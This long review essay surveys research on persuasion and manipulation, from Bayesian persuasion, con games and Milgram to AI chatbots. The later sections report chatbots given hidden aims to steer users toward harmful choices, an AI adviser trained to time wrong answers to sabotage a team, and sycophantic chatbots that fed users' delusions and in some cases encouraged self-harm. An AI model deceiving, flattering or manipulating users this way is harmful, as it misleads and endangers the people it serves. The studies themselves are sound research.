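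He starts from the fact that clever people work hard on arguments against such claims, often using methods that a layperson can't assess. She should therefore expect to meet some that she can't answer. Meeting one should not change her mind much, because it is not very surprising. The earlier calculation gives the same result for an argument in favour of a claim, since the chance that the claim is false falls only from 90% to 88.7%. This is compatible with Harman's solution. Doug's report destroys knowledge because the man had no reason to expect it, whereas anyone who has heard of vaccine sceptics should expect them to have a polished argument.

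Fantl argues that a person can distrust her judgement of an opponent's argument and still trust her judgement of her own, because people can be better at judging some kinds of evidence than others. She may keep her belief if it rests on evidence she can assess, and discount an argument that relies on evidence she can't, such as advanced statistics. He accepts the odd consequence that an amateur can keep knowledge that an expert would lose, because an expert who can't find the flaw has more reason to worry that there isn't one.

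Fantl's reply works well for someone who saw an event herself. It works less well for vaccines, because most people who trust them can't assess the statistics in their favour either. Their belief rests on trust in doctors, so Huemer's defence of experts supports it better than Fantl's defence of amateurs. Fantl also warns that finding a flaw in an argument may prove little, since people readily find faults even in sound arguments they dislike.

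Fantl concludes that people often shouldn't engage with arguments they can't answer but know to be misleading. He argues that listening with an open mind means being willing to become less confident because of something one knows to be misleading, while listening with a closed mind can be insincere or disrespectful. McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, disagrees about closed-minded listening and thinks people can engage fruitfully with claims they know to be false.

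In the philosopher Heather Battaly's account, whether refusal is reasonable depends more on circumstances. Battaly (2018) defines closed-mindedness as being unwilling or unable to engage seriously with relevant intellectual options. It is normally a vice, but she argues that it becomes a virtue in an "epistemically hostile" environment, such as one full of falsehoods and unreliable sources. This is partly because being convinced by a skilled liar has little value. A person there who already knows the truth has little to gain from hearing another argument and could easily lose what she knows.

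### When the person refusing is wrong

These defences work best for people who are already right, but people who are wrong can use them too. A flat-earther also expects clever arguments from the other side and distrusts mathematics she can't follow. If she gives the round Earth one chance in a thousand, even evidence as strong as the archive document would raise this only to about 2%. Cult leaders commonly tell their followers that the outside world is hostile, so Battaly's exception can also be abused.

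*Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* distinguishes between what would benefit a person and what her knowledge gives her reason to do. Suppose a dying woman has a cup in front of her that contains a cure, but she doesn't know this. In one sense she should drink it, because it would save her, but she has no reason to, given what she knows. Likewise, if a person knows the truth, ignoring contrary evidence would keep her right, but she may not know that she knows it. The paper defends ignoring such evidence when a person also knows that she knows. But someone who is wrongly certain will think she meets this condition, so in practice she will ignore evidence against whatever she feels sure of.

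Ignoring evidence can also make a belief seem better supported than it is. Robert Millikan, who won the Nobel Prize in 1923, measured the electron's charge on tiny droplets and set aside many measurements that looked wrong. The historian Gerald Holton read his notebooks in 1978 and was shocked by how much contrary data Millikan had left out. The philosopher Rachel Fraser considers it viciously circular to use an expected answer to choose the data that confirm it. A defender can reply that someone who has nearly finished a jigsaw is right to put aside pieces that evidently belong to another puzzle. Both descriptions can fit the same scientist, who may not be able to tell whether he is reasoning in a circle or setting aside irrelevant data.

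If everyone refused unfamiliar arguments, mistakes that experts share would last longer. Alexander admits this, and thinks that people who never learn to distrust arguments are more likely to join cranks or terrorists but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong. In the early 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium caused many stomach ulcers, which most specialists blamed on acid and stress. A patient who followed Huemer's advice would have sided with the specialists and been wrong. But doctors had good reason to wait for trials, and medical opinion changed when these showed that antibiotics cured ulcers.

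Refusal can also leave people with true beliefs they don't understand. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1859 that "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." McGuire's experiments on beliefs about toothbrushing suggest that such people are easier to persuade when someone challenges their beliefs. Even deliberate falsehoods can be informative. According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, intelligence analysts in the Second World War searched German propaganda for clues about shortages and the accuracy of bombing.

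Many of these drawbacks come from refusing permanently. The customer can decline to buy the car today and show the dealer's diagrams to the mechanic, who may be able to tell her whether the dealer's argument is sound.

### Steering a judge who reasons perfectly

*Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, shows that a person can manipulate even someone who always revises her beliefs correctly, and can do so without lying. In its example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and a judge wants to be right and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to carry out and must report the result truthfully. The judge knows how the investigation works.

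With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With one that always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also three in seven of the innocent ones. For 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminated, so convicted | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Cleared, so acquitted | 0 | 40 | 40 |

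Half of the incriminated defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty.

The prosecutor can't do any better than this, because a perfect reasoner's beliefs must average out to the belief she started with. The same is true of the listener who began at 10%. The skilled arguer convinces her 71% of the time, which takes her to 11.3%, and when he fails she should drop to about 6.9%, so the average is still 10%. The judge's beliefs must likewise average 30%. If she convicts a fraction *q* of defendants and is at least 50% sure of guilt each time, then:

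0.5 × *q* ≤ 0.3, so *q* ≤ 0.6

The judge is no worse off than she would have been without the investigation. Without it, she would have acquitted everyone and been right about the 70 innocent defendants. With it, she is right about the 30 guilty people she convicts and the 40 innocent people she acquits, which is again 70. The prosecutor has influenced her a great deal without making her less accurate. The harm falls on the 30 innocent defendants she convicts, who would otherwise have gone free.

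Better reasoning can't protect the judge, because she already reasons without mistakes, but she could demand more certainty. If she convicted only when at least 90% sure, the prosecutor could win convictions in at most 0.3 / 0.9, or about 33%, of cases, and only about three of every 100 defendants would be wrongly convicted. She would do better still to choose the investigation herself, as a car buyer does when she hires her own mechanic instead of relying on the dealer's inspection.

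The result depends on the judge knowing how the investigation works. Suppose the prosecutor secretly used a test that incriminated everybody. A judge who thought the test was reliable would convict all 100 defendants and be right about only 30 of them. If she had refused to look at the evidence, she would have acquitted them all and been right about 70.

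## How repeated contact shapes choices

Someone who deals with the same person many times can try something, see how that person reacts and adjust. A car dealer who phones a customer every week, for example, soon learns which kinds of call she cuts short. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example can't do this, because he has to choose his investigation before he knows how the judge will react. In principle, enough rounds of trying and adjusting could turn many small influences into a large one.

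### An opponent trained on an imitation person

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a program that learns to steer people's choices. In their first task, people chose 100 times between two squares on a screen. Each choice earned either one cent, shown by a smiling face, or nothing, shown by a sad face. Before each choice, the program, called the adversary, set whether each square would pay. Its goal was to make people prefer one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session.

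An adversary that learns by trial and error needs far more practice than human volunteers could give it, so Dezfouli and colleagues first trained a small neural network to imitate people. The network learned to predict each choice from the choices and rewards before it, using data from 484 people who had done the task without an adversary. The researchers then trained the adversary against this network. The adversary scored a point whenever the network chose the target, and over hundreds of thousands of rounds it learned which placements of rewards led to the most points.

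Finally, the adversary played against 157 real people. The predictive network tracked each person's choices and gave the adversary an updated prediction of their next choice. On average, people chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76% for the imitation person, though both squares had the same number of rewards.

The adversary's tactic relied on people seeing only the reward from the square they chose. It began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once a person had settled on the target, the adversary assigned rewards to the other square, where that person was unlikely to find them. It also rewarded the target less often to save rewards for later, and temporarily increased them if the person began to stray. In one simulation, the simulated person tended to return to the target after trying the other square and getting no reward. The adversary learned to put a reward on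 the other square just after each of these attempts.

Suppose someone chooses the target 70 times and finds 20 of its rewards, and chooses the other square 30 times and finds only 3. In her experience, the target gives a reward 29% of the time and the other square 10%, so she sensibly concludes from a rigged sample that the target is better. She could discover the truth only by choosing the square that seems worse more often.

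An adversary was less effective against a kind of learner it had not been trained on. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard formula for learning from rewards, and it steered 73% of that formula's choices to the target option. Against the model that imitated people, it steered only 58%.

### Errors and trust

The second task tested how well people can hold back a habitual response. They had to press a key for a common shape, which appeared in 90% of 350 trials, and do nothing for a rare one. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare shapes. The 139 people who faced its order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw the shapes in random order. It put more of the rare shapes near the end, when people were making more mistakes, but still spread them out, presumably because a cluster would have made people more careful.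 This adversary received no information about anyone's responses, so its modest success came from exploiting general patterns in human behavior rather than adjusting to each person.

The third task was a ten-round trust game in which a person played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. In each round, the investor received 20 units worth a cent each and could give any number of them to the trustee. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the trustee decided how much to send back.

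Dezfouli and colleagues trained one version of the adversary to earn as much as possible. Against 209 people, it repaid generously at first, which encouraged them to invest, then cut its repayments sharply and sent back nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. The researchers used the same method to train another version to make the two players' earnings as equal as possible. This version also built trust first, but then shared the gains from the larger investments, leaving a smaller gap between the players' earnings than the random trustee did.

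### Choice engineering

The task with the two squares came from a competition. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) invited researchers to design reward schedules that would make people favour one of two options, again with 25 rewards on each. They wanted to test whether "choice engineering", which uses mathematical models of how people choose, works better than psychological rules of thumb. In their simulations, a fixed schedule designed for a Q-learner made it choose the target option 64% of the time. A crude schedule that put the target's rewards first and the other option's last reached 55%, while a schedule designed for a different model reached only 53%, which suggests that engineering choices with the wrong model can work less well than a simple rule of thumb.

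The competition tested the entries on more than 3,000 people, and accounts differ on which of the two approaches won. The organisers' paper, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), concludes that engineering was the most successful method. According to Neuroscience News' *Modeling Human Behavior with Math*, the winning schedule used a model called CATIE, which combines average past rewards with recent trends, habit and a tendency to explore.

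However, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, report that their entry beat all the others without using a mathematical model of choice. It rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, and so on, until the person tried the other option. People chose the target 69.8% of the time. The two claims are probably compatible, because the organisers' result seems to concern schedules fixed in advance, whereas this one responded to each choice. *Behind RaCaS*, the designers' own account, puts their best fixed schedule at about 64%, so responding to each person seems to have added roughly six percentage points.

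So a strategy based on the simple hunch that people like patterns did about as well as Dezfouli's trained adversary. It also cost people little. Those who showed little preference for either option found 28 rewards on average, while everyone else found 24.6, a difference of about three cents.

*Learning to Lie* (2025) applies similar methods to teams that include an AI adviser. Its attacker tries to lower the team's score over a 25-round game by planning when to give wrong answers, using a model of how much each member influences the others.

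In these experiments the manipulator controlled every reward and saw every response. People had only a few possible actions and no one else to ask. So little money was at stake that they had no strong reason to investigate. A dealer can't control what other dealers charge or what a customer's brother tells her about engines. An app that sets its users' rewards and records their every tap comes closer to these experimental conditions, although users can still close the app.

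### Confidence tricks

The selfish trustee's method is an old one. *The Big Con* (1940), by the linguist David Maurer, describes how professional swindlers in the United States befriended a wealthy traveller, let him in on a supposedly certain bet and allowed him to win. They called this early win "the convincer". Then they sent him home to fetch a much larger sum, which he lost.

Online investment frauds work in much the same way. A stranger strikes up a friendship or romance by text message and, after weeks of conversation, mentions a profitable way to trade cryptocurrency. The victim sees gains on a fake trading site and may be able to withdraw a little money, so she invests more. Americans reported losing about $5.8 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2024, according to the FBI.

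Financial knowledge doesn't always protect people. In 2023 Shan Hanes, the chief executive of a small bank in Kansas, sent $47 million of the bank's money to such a scheme. The bank collapsed, and a judge later sentenced him to 24 years in prison. One message could not have made Hanes go that far. But he seems to have wanted money throughout, and the fraudsters exploited this. In Armstrong's terms, they got him to perform a series of specific actions, but there is no sign that they changed his values or took over his will.

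Large losses are also weak evidence of how easily the average person falls for these schemes, because fraudsters can contact huge numbers of people and concentrate on the few who respond. In 2012 Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, used this to explain why so many fraudulent emails tell an absurd story about a Nigerian fortune. Sending emails costs almost nothing, but each reply takes the fraudster hours of work. An absurd story puts off sceptical people who would have dropped out later anyway. Herley's argument was theoretical, but it suggests that a fraud can be very profitable even if almost everyone resists it.

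Starting with a small request can make people more willing to grant a large one. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly road-safety sign on their lawns. Of those who had received no earlier request, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had accepted a tiny sign about safe driving two weeks before. Later research found a much weaker effect on average, with a correlation of about 0.15, and many studies found none.

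### The telephone impostor

The man who phoned fast-food restaurants pretending to be a police officer also began with small requests. In the best-documented case, in 2004, he told an assistant manager at a McDonald's in Kentucky that an 18-year-old employee had stolen a purse. He asked the manager to search the employee's belongings and then her clothes. Over more than three hours, he gave further orders to the manager and then to the manager's fiancé, who sexually assaulted the employee. The call ended after a maintenance worker refused to take part.

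Police linked about 70 similar calls to restaurants and shops across the United States. A jury acquitted the one man who stood trial for the Kentucky call.

A caller who hears hesitation can respond immediately by invoking the law or promising that a real officer is on the way. Like the adversary, he also controls what the manager knows, because he is her only source of information about the supposed investigation. But nobody knows how many managers hung up on him. If he made hundreds of calls, 70 successes would mean most people refused.

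### Milgram's experiments

In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, volunteers thought they were helping with a study of memory. An experimenter told them to give a man in another room an electric shock for each wrong answer, raising the voltage by 15 volts each time. The man was an actor and received no shocks. If a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter used set phrases, from "please continue" to "you have no other choice, you must go on". In the first published version, 26 of 40 men continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

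This is the best-known result, but Milgram ran many versions of the experiment. In 2014 Alexander Haslam and colleagues combined 21 of them and found that about 44% of 740 people obeyed to the end. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only about one person in five obeyed to the end, and some pretended to give stronger shocks than they did. When two other supposed volunteers refused to go on, only 10% continued to the end. The telephone result is consistent with the restaurant calls, because an impostor who fails with one manager can call another.

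Jerry Burger repeated part of Milgram's experiment in 2009, stopping at 150 volts for ethical reasons. About 70% of participants were ready to go further, slightly fewer than in Milgram's comparable version.

Psychologists now disagree about whether "obedience" is the right word. Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that people continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed in the study's scientific purpose. In Burger's replication, nobody carried on after hearing "you have no other choice", the phrase that sounded most like an order. In 2020, Gina Perry and colleagues reanalysed Milgram's unpublished data and found that people who were sure the man was in pain were more likely to stop, so some of those who continued may have guessed that the shocks were fake.

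Both criticisms make people look less automatically obedient. They are less reassuring about manipulation, because someone who can make harmful work seem worthwhile may not need to give orders.

### Brainwashing

A prison camp or a religious commune can work on people for years, far longer than the hour an experimenter has with volunteers. The American journalist Edward Hunter popularised the word "brainwashing" in 1950 to describe what he believed the Chinese Communists could do to a mind. The idea spread during the Korean War, when captured American airmen confessed to dropping germ bombs.

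The Chinese held American prisoners for up to three years. The captors made prisoners attend lectures, rewarded those who cooperated, and broke up friendships by encouraging them to inform on one another. Edgar Schein, a psychologist who interviewed returning prisoners in 1953, described how the captors started with trivial demands and slowly increased them. An American army study judged that about 15% of the prisoners had collaborated to a serious extent. But around 4,400 came home and only 21 refused to, and most of those 21 eventually returned to the United States. Airmen who had confessed withdrew their confessions once they were free. The camps changed what many prisoners said and did in captivity, but changed the lasting beliefs of very few.

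Fears of brainwashing later shifted to new religions, particularly the Unification Church, whose members were known as Moonies. The sociologist Eileen Barker followed about a thousand people who attended the church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979.

| Outcome | Share of those who attended |
|---|---|
| Did not join | about 90% |
| Joined for more than a week | 8% |
| Still members two years later | less than 4% |

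The psychiatrist Marc Galanter found something similar in the United States, where nine of 104 workshop guests joined. The rate among everyone the church approached must have been lower, since these guests were interested enough to attend. The technique failed with about nine in ten willing guests, and most people who did join left within two years, which would not happen if it could overwhelm anyone's will.

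Barker's figures cover only recruitment, so they don't show what a group can do to the few who stay. In 1978 more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died at their settlement in Guyana, most of them from poison. About 300 were children, and armed guards surrounded the others, so the deaths can't all be treated as suicides. But some adults seem to have taken the poison willingly. They had spent years in the movement, and many had given it their homes and savings and cut themselves off from anyone who might have argued with Jones. This is perhaps the strongest evidence that long contact can lead people to act against their most basic interests, but Jones needed control over almost every part of their lives, and they had already chosen to follow him.

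### What hypnosis can do

Hypnosis supposedly achieves the same thing in minutes, and it does have real effects on some people. In 2019, Trevor Thompson and colleagues combined 85 experiments on pain and found that hypnotic suggestions reduced it by 42% in the most suggestible people and by 29% in moderately suggestible people. In 2002, Amir Raz and colleagues told highly suggestible people that words on a screen would look like meaningless symbols. People are normally slow to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in blue, but this suggestion removed the delay.

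In 1965 Martin Orne and Frederick Evans tested whether hypnosis could control people's behaviour. They asked six hypnotised people to pick up a venomous snake, take a coin out of acid and throw the acid at an assistant, with hidden precautions to keep everyone safe. Five of them did all three, as did all six people who had been asked to pretend to be hypnotised. Afterwards, participants explained that they had trusted the experimenters not to let anyone get hurt. That trust can account for what they did, so the results don't show that hypnosis can overcome a person's will.

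### When the manipulator is a chatbot

A chatbot can adjust to each reply, as a human trickster does, but it can talk to millions of people at once. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 233 people. Each person read about three situations, such as choosing a product or dealing with a conflict, and rated four options for each, one good and three harmful. They then discussed the decision with an AI assistant and rated the options again. Some had a neutral assistant, some had one that secretly aimed to promote a harmful option, and the rest had one with the same aim and a list of psychological tactics.

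| Assistant | Switched to a harmful option, financial | Switched to a harmful option, emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The financial figures in the paper's abstract are somewhat different (35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the one with a hidden aim), but the gap is still large. The list of tactics made no clear difference to how many people switched. Most people described the manipulative assistants as helpful. In the financial situations, 13% of those whose assistant had only a hidden aim mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, as did 29% of those whose assistant also used tactics.

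The decisions were imaginary, so participants lost no money by trusting the assistant and had little reason to check its claims elsewhere. Sabour and colleagues also did not compare the chatbots with a fixed text making the same case. The trial therefore can't show how much of the effect came from adjusting to each person and how much came from recommending a bad product to someone with no other source of advice.

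### Delusions and long conversations

Since 2025, journalists and doctors have described people who developed delusions during weeks or months of talking to a chatbot. One of them, an accountant named Eugene Torres, began using a chatbot for office work and came to believe he was living in a false reality. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites almost 300 cases recorded by the Human Line Project, a support group, along with reports that link serious cases to at least 14 deaths.

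Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, is a suspected cause of users' spiraling into false certainty. Suppose a man gives his new theory of physics a 1% chance of being right, and treats each approving reply as 1.5 times as likely if the theory is right as if it is wrong. Ten approving replies multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which raises the probability to about 37%. His arithmetic is correct, but he wrongly assumes that the replies depend on whether the theory is right. If the chatbot would have approved of any theory, its replies are not evidence, and he should still be at 1%. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* uses a formal model of such conversations to argue that even a perfect reasoner can become falsely certain.

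In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them. Most of the conversations were with OpenAI's GPT-4o. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched human judges' labels about 78% of the time. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and over a third attributed grand significance to users or their ideas. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was much more likely to express it too within its next few messages. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after romantic messages as after others, though people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to express romantic interest.

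Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm in just over half of these cases and encouraged or assisted it in about 10%.

These logs show how a spiral unfolds, but not how common spirals are or whether the chatbot started them. Moore and colleagues recruited people who reported harm and excluded logs without signs of delusion. Some of these people may already have been falling ill, and early psychosis may itself lead someone to talk to a chatbot all night, though the chatbot could still have made matters worse. Moore and colleagues also cite a review of a large set of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed. That number is also hard to interpret because many psychiatrists may never have asked about chatbot use.

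*DelusionEval* (2026) had current chatbots continue parts of real conversations from 18 people who had been through delusional spirals. These newer models still showed behaviour typical of the spirals. The test measures how chatbots act in conversations that have already gone wrong, which are probably rare.

Estimates of how many chatbot users show signs of psychosis or mania come mainly from the companies that run the chatbots. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of either. With around 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people a week. But psychotic illness is common enough that a service of this size would have many affected users even if it harmed nobody, so the figure can't be used to determine whether ChatGPT contributed to their symptoms.

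A trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks in 2025. At the end, those who used it most were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers assigned participants to different kinds of conversation, but participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot.

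People can lose some of their independent judgement without becoming deluded. In experiments that Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became surer that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. In early 2026 Mrinank Sharma, a researcher at Anthropic, and colleagues published an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. They looked for those that could seriously distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, such as when Claude confirmed a conspiracy theory or wrote a message to a partner that the user then sent unchanged. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. Users tended to rate the potentially distorting conversations higher than others, so a company that trains its chatbot to please people could make them more common.

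## How far persuasion moves people when it is measured

A chatbot that leads one user in a thousand into a delusion may barely affect the other 999, so such cases don't show how far persuasion moves people on average. To measure that, researchers have to compare people who received a message with similar people who did not. Such comparisons have mostly found very small effects for political campaigns, but recent experiments with conversational AI have found much larger ones, at least in the short term.

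### What counts as an effect

Suppose 60% of people who watched a carmaker's advertisement like its cars, compared with 50% of those who didn't watch it. The advertisement may have done nothing, because people who already like the cars are more likely to watch. Researchers avoid this problem by choosing at random who watches. The two groups should then be alike apart from the advertisement, so the same difference would mean that it had an effect of 10 percentage points. Researchers can seldom do this with real campaigns. As The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work?* points out, a candidate can't run a second campaign as a control group, and none would give up television advertising just to see what happened.

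Researchers also use "points" for movement along a scale. If people rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 and the average rises from 50 to 60, that is again 10 points, but everyone may have shifted slightly rather than one person in ten changing sides. A change of opinion may also have no effect on what people do, and it may fade within weeks, so it matters what researchers measured and when.

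### Letters, doorsteps and advertisements

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments on American campaigns that sent letters, phoned voters, knocked on doors or advertised. Their best estimate was that contact in the last two months of a general election persuaded about one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading. They then ran nine studies of their own with a canvassing organisation and found an average effect of zero.

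Inattention can't explain the result of those nine studies, because canvassers discussed the election with voters at their doors. Rival campaigns didn't cancel the effect either, since they couldn't know which voters were in the control group. Kalla and Broockman think that by the end of a general election voters have already heard the arguments they care to remember, and that most of them decide by party label. Ballot measures, in which people vote directly on a policy, carry no party label, and campaign contact moved the vote on them by about three points. Contact long before a general election also seemed to have an effect of about two points when researchers measured it immediately. That estimate is imprecise, and the effect had disappeared in the studies where researchers measured it again later.

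Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message*, tested advertisements from the 2016 presidential race on 34,000 Americans during the campaign. They randomly assigned people to watch campaign advertisements or one for car insurance, then questioned them immediately afterwards. Across 49 advertisements and 59 experiments, the average rating of a candidate moved by 0.05 on a five-point scale. Voting intentions moved by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* gives 0.43 as the largest positive effect on ratings in any single experiment. With 59 experiments, one or two large results will turn up by chance, and a journal that published only those would make advertising look powerful.

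### Matching the message to the person

Even if the average effect is small, a message could still have a large effect on the people it suits. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, claimed it could fit political advertisements to voters' personalities. It had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, but no public evidence shows that its methods won votes.

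The best-known evidence for psychological targeting is a 2017 study in which Sandra Matz and colleagues advertised cosmetics on Facebook to women whose "likes" suggested they were outgoing or reserved. Women who saw an advertisement suited to their personality were about 1.5 times as likely to buy something. Purchases were rare, with 390 among about three million people reached. Dean Eckles and colleagues objected that Facebook's software had not randomly assigned the advertisements within each audience, so the groups who saw them may have differed from the start. Matz and her colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results.

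Coppock and colleagues looked for larger effects among Democrats, Republicans, independents and people in closely fought states, and found little difference. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* argues, however, that researchers who study averages neglect the groups that campaigns target. Minali Aggarwal and colleagues found some support for this in an experiment with two million American voters in 2020. Eight months of online advertising against Trump had no average effect on turnout, but it raised turnout by 0.4 points among people likely to support Joe Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among likely Trump supporters. Effects of that size could matter in a close race, though they involve very few people.

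Campaigns may do better by testing who responds than by guessing from personality. The organisation that worked with Kalla and Broockman tried its message on a sample of voters early in the race, then concentrated on the groups that had responded. According to the Scholars Strategy Network (2017), this gained it 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state than its usual targeting.

### Conversations with a chatbot

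Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can answer objections. In a study published in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. A chatbot based on GPT-4 then argued against it in three rounds of written conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, but hardly changed among people who discussed something else with the chatbot. The effect was just as large two months later. A fact-checker judged 99% of a sample of the chatbot's claims to be true.

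This suggests that even committed believers respond to good evidence. But in 2026 Costello and colleagues reported that when people were unsure about a conspiracy theory, a chatbot arguing for it raised their belief about as much as one arguing against it lowered their belief. A further conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the increase.

A chatbot isn't always more persuasive than a video. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to persuade people that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge local residents. Some of the 5,198 participants discussed the issue with a chatbot, and others watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the policy. Support rose by about 13 percentage points in both groups. On a broader index of support for immigrants,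 slightly more than half of the effect remained after five weeks. In a second experiment, campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds were at least as persuasive as a newer chatbot. These effects are far larger than those of the presidential advertisements, which suggests that the subject matters at least as much as the medium.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, investigated what makes a chatbot persuasive by having 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinion by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale. Talking to a model moved people 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

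When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models people's initial opinions and reasons, and sometimes their age, gender and politics, the models' persuasive effect rose by only 0.43 points on average. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its effect much more, from 8.3 points to 10.6. Models told to appeal to people's moral values or to draw out their personal experiences were less persuasive than models simply told to be persuasive.

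As models became more persuasive, they often became less accurate. When researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62% of its checkable claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to explain the gain in persuasiveness, since another model that was told to make up information made more false claims but was no more convincing. Perhaps a model that has to produce many claims quickly gets more of them wrong.

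### Against debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI with skilled, motivated human persuaders. Volunteers rated a British policy proposal, then discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a person, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

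The human persuaders included canvassers from a British fundraising firm, online workers who had made it through a four-round persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
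| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tenth in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they used more facts, but the improvement in their results was too small to be statistically significant.

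The AI's main advantage was speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. More claims may give people more reasons to change their minds, or make it more likely that one argument appeals to them. People may also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The experiment doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

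People were poor at checking what they read. When more of a partner's claims were false, people were hardly any more likely to suspect that partner of lying (a correlation of 0.05). A debater who types slowly gives the other person time to think of an objection, while the unrestricted AI gave people much more to check.

A change of opinion need not lead to action. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, an earlier paper, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), showed that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be unrelated. They therefore gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassing firm had raised money for years. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. However, it is easy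 to agree to give away part of an unexpected pound.

Most of the effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers questioned many of the same people again, typically ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

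The contest also suited the AI because it took place in writing, between strangers, and nobody could paste in a prepared answer. A salesperson who can see a customer's face, or a friend she already trusts, might do better than the debaters.

### Making a wrong answer look right

These experiments mostly tested open argument, although some of the arguments were false. Direct tests of manipulative tactics, such as the one by Sabour and colleagues, are much rarer.

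Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested whether an explanation can make people trust a wrong answer. More than 200 people reported how much they trusted an AI's answers, each of which came with an explanation. Some answers were wrong, and the researchers varied the reasoning, evidence, tone and layout of the explanations to see what made them convincing. People trusted these wrong answers almost as much as correct ones with honest explanations.

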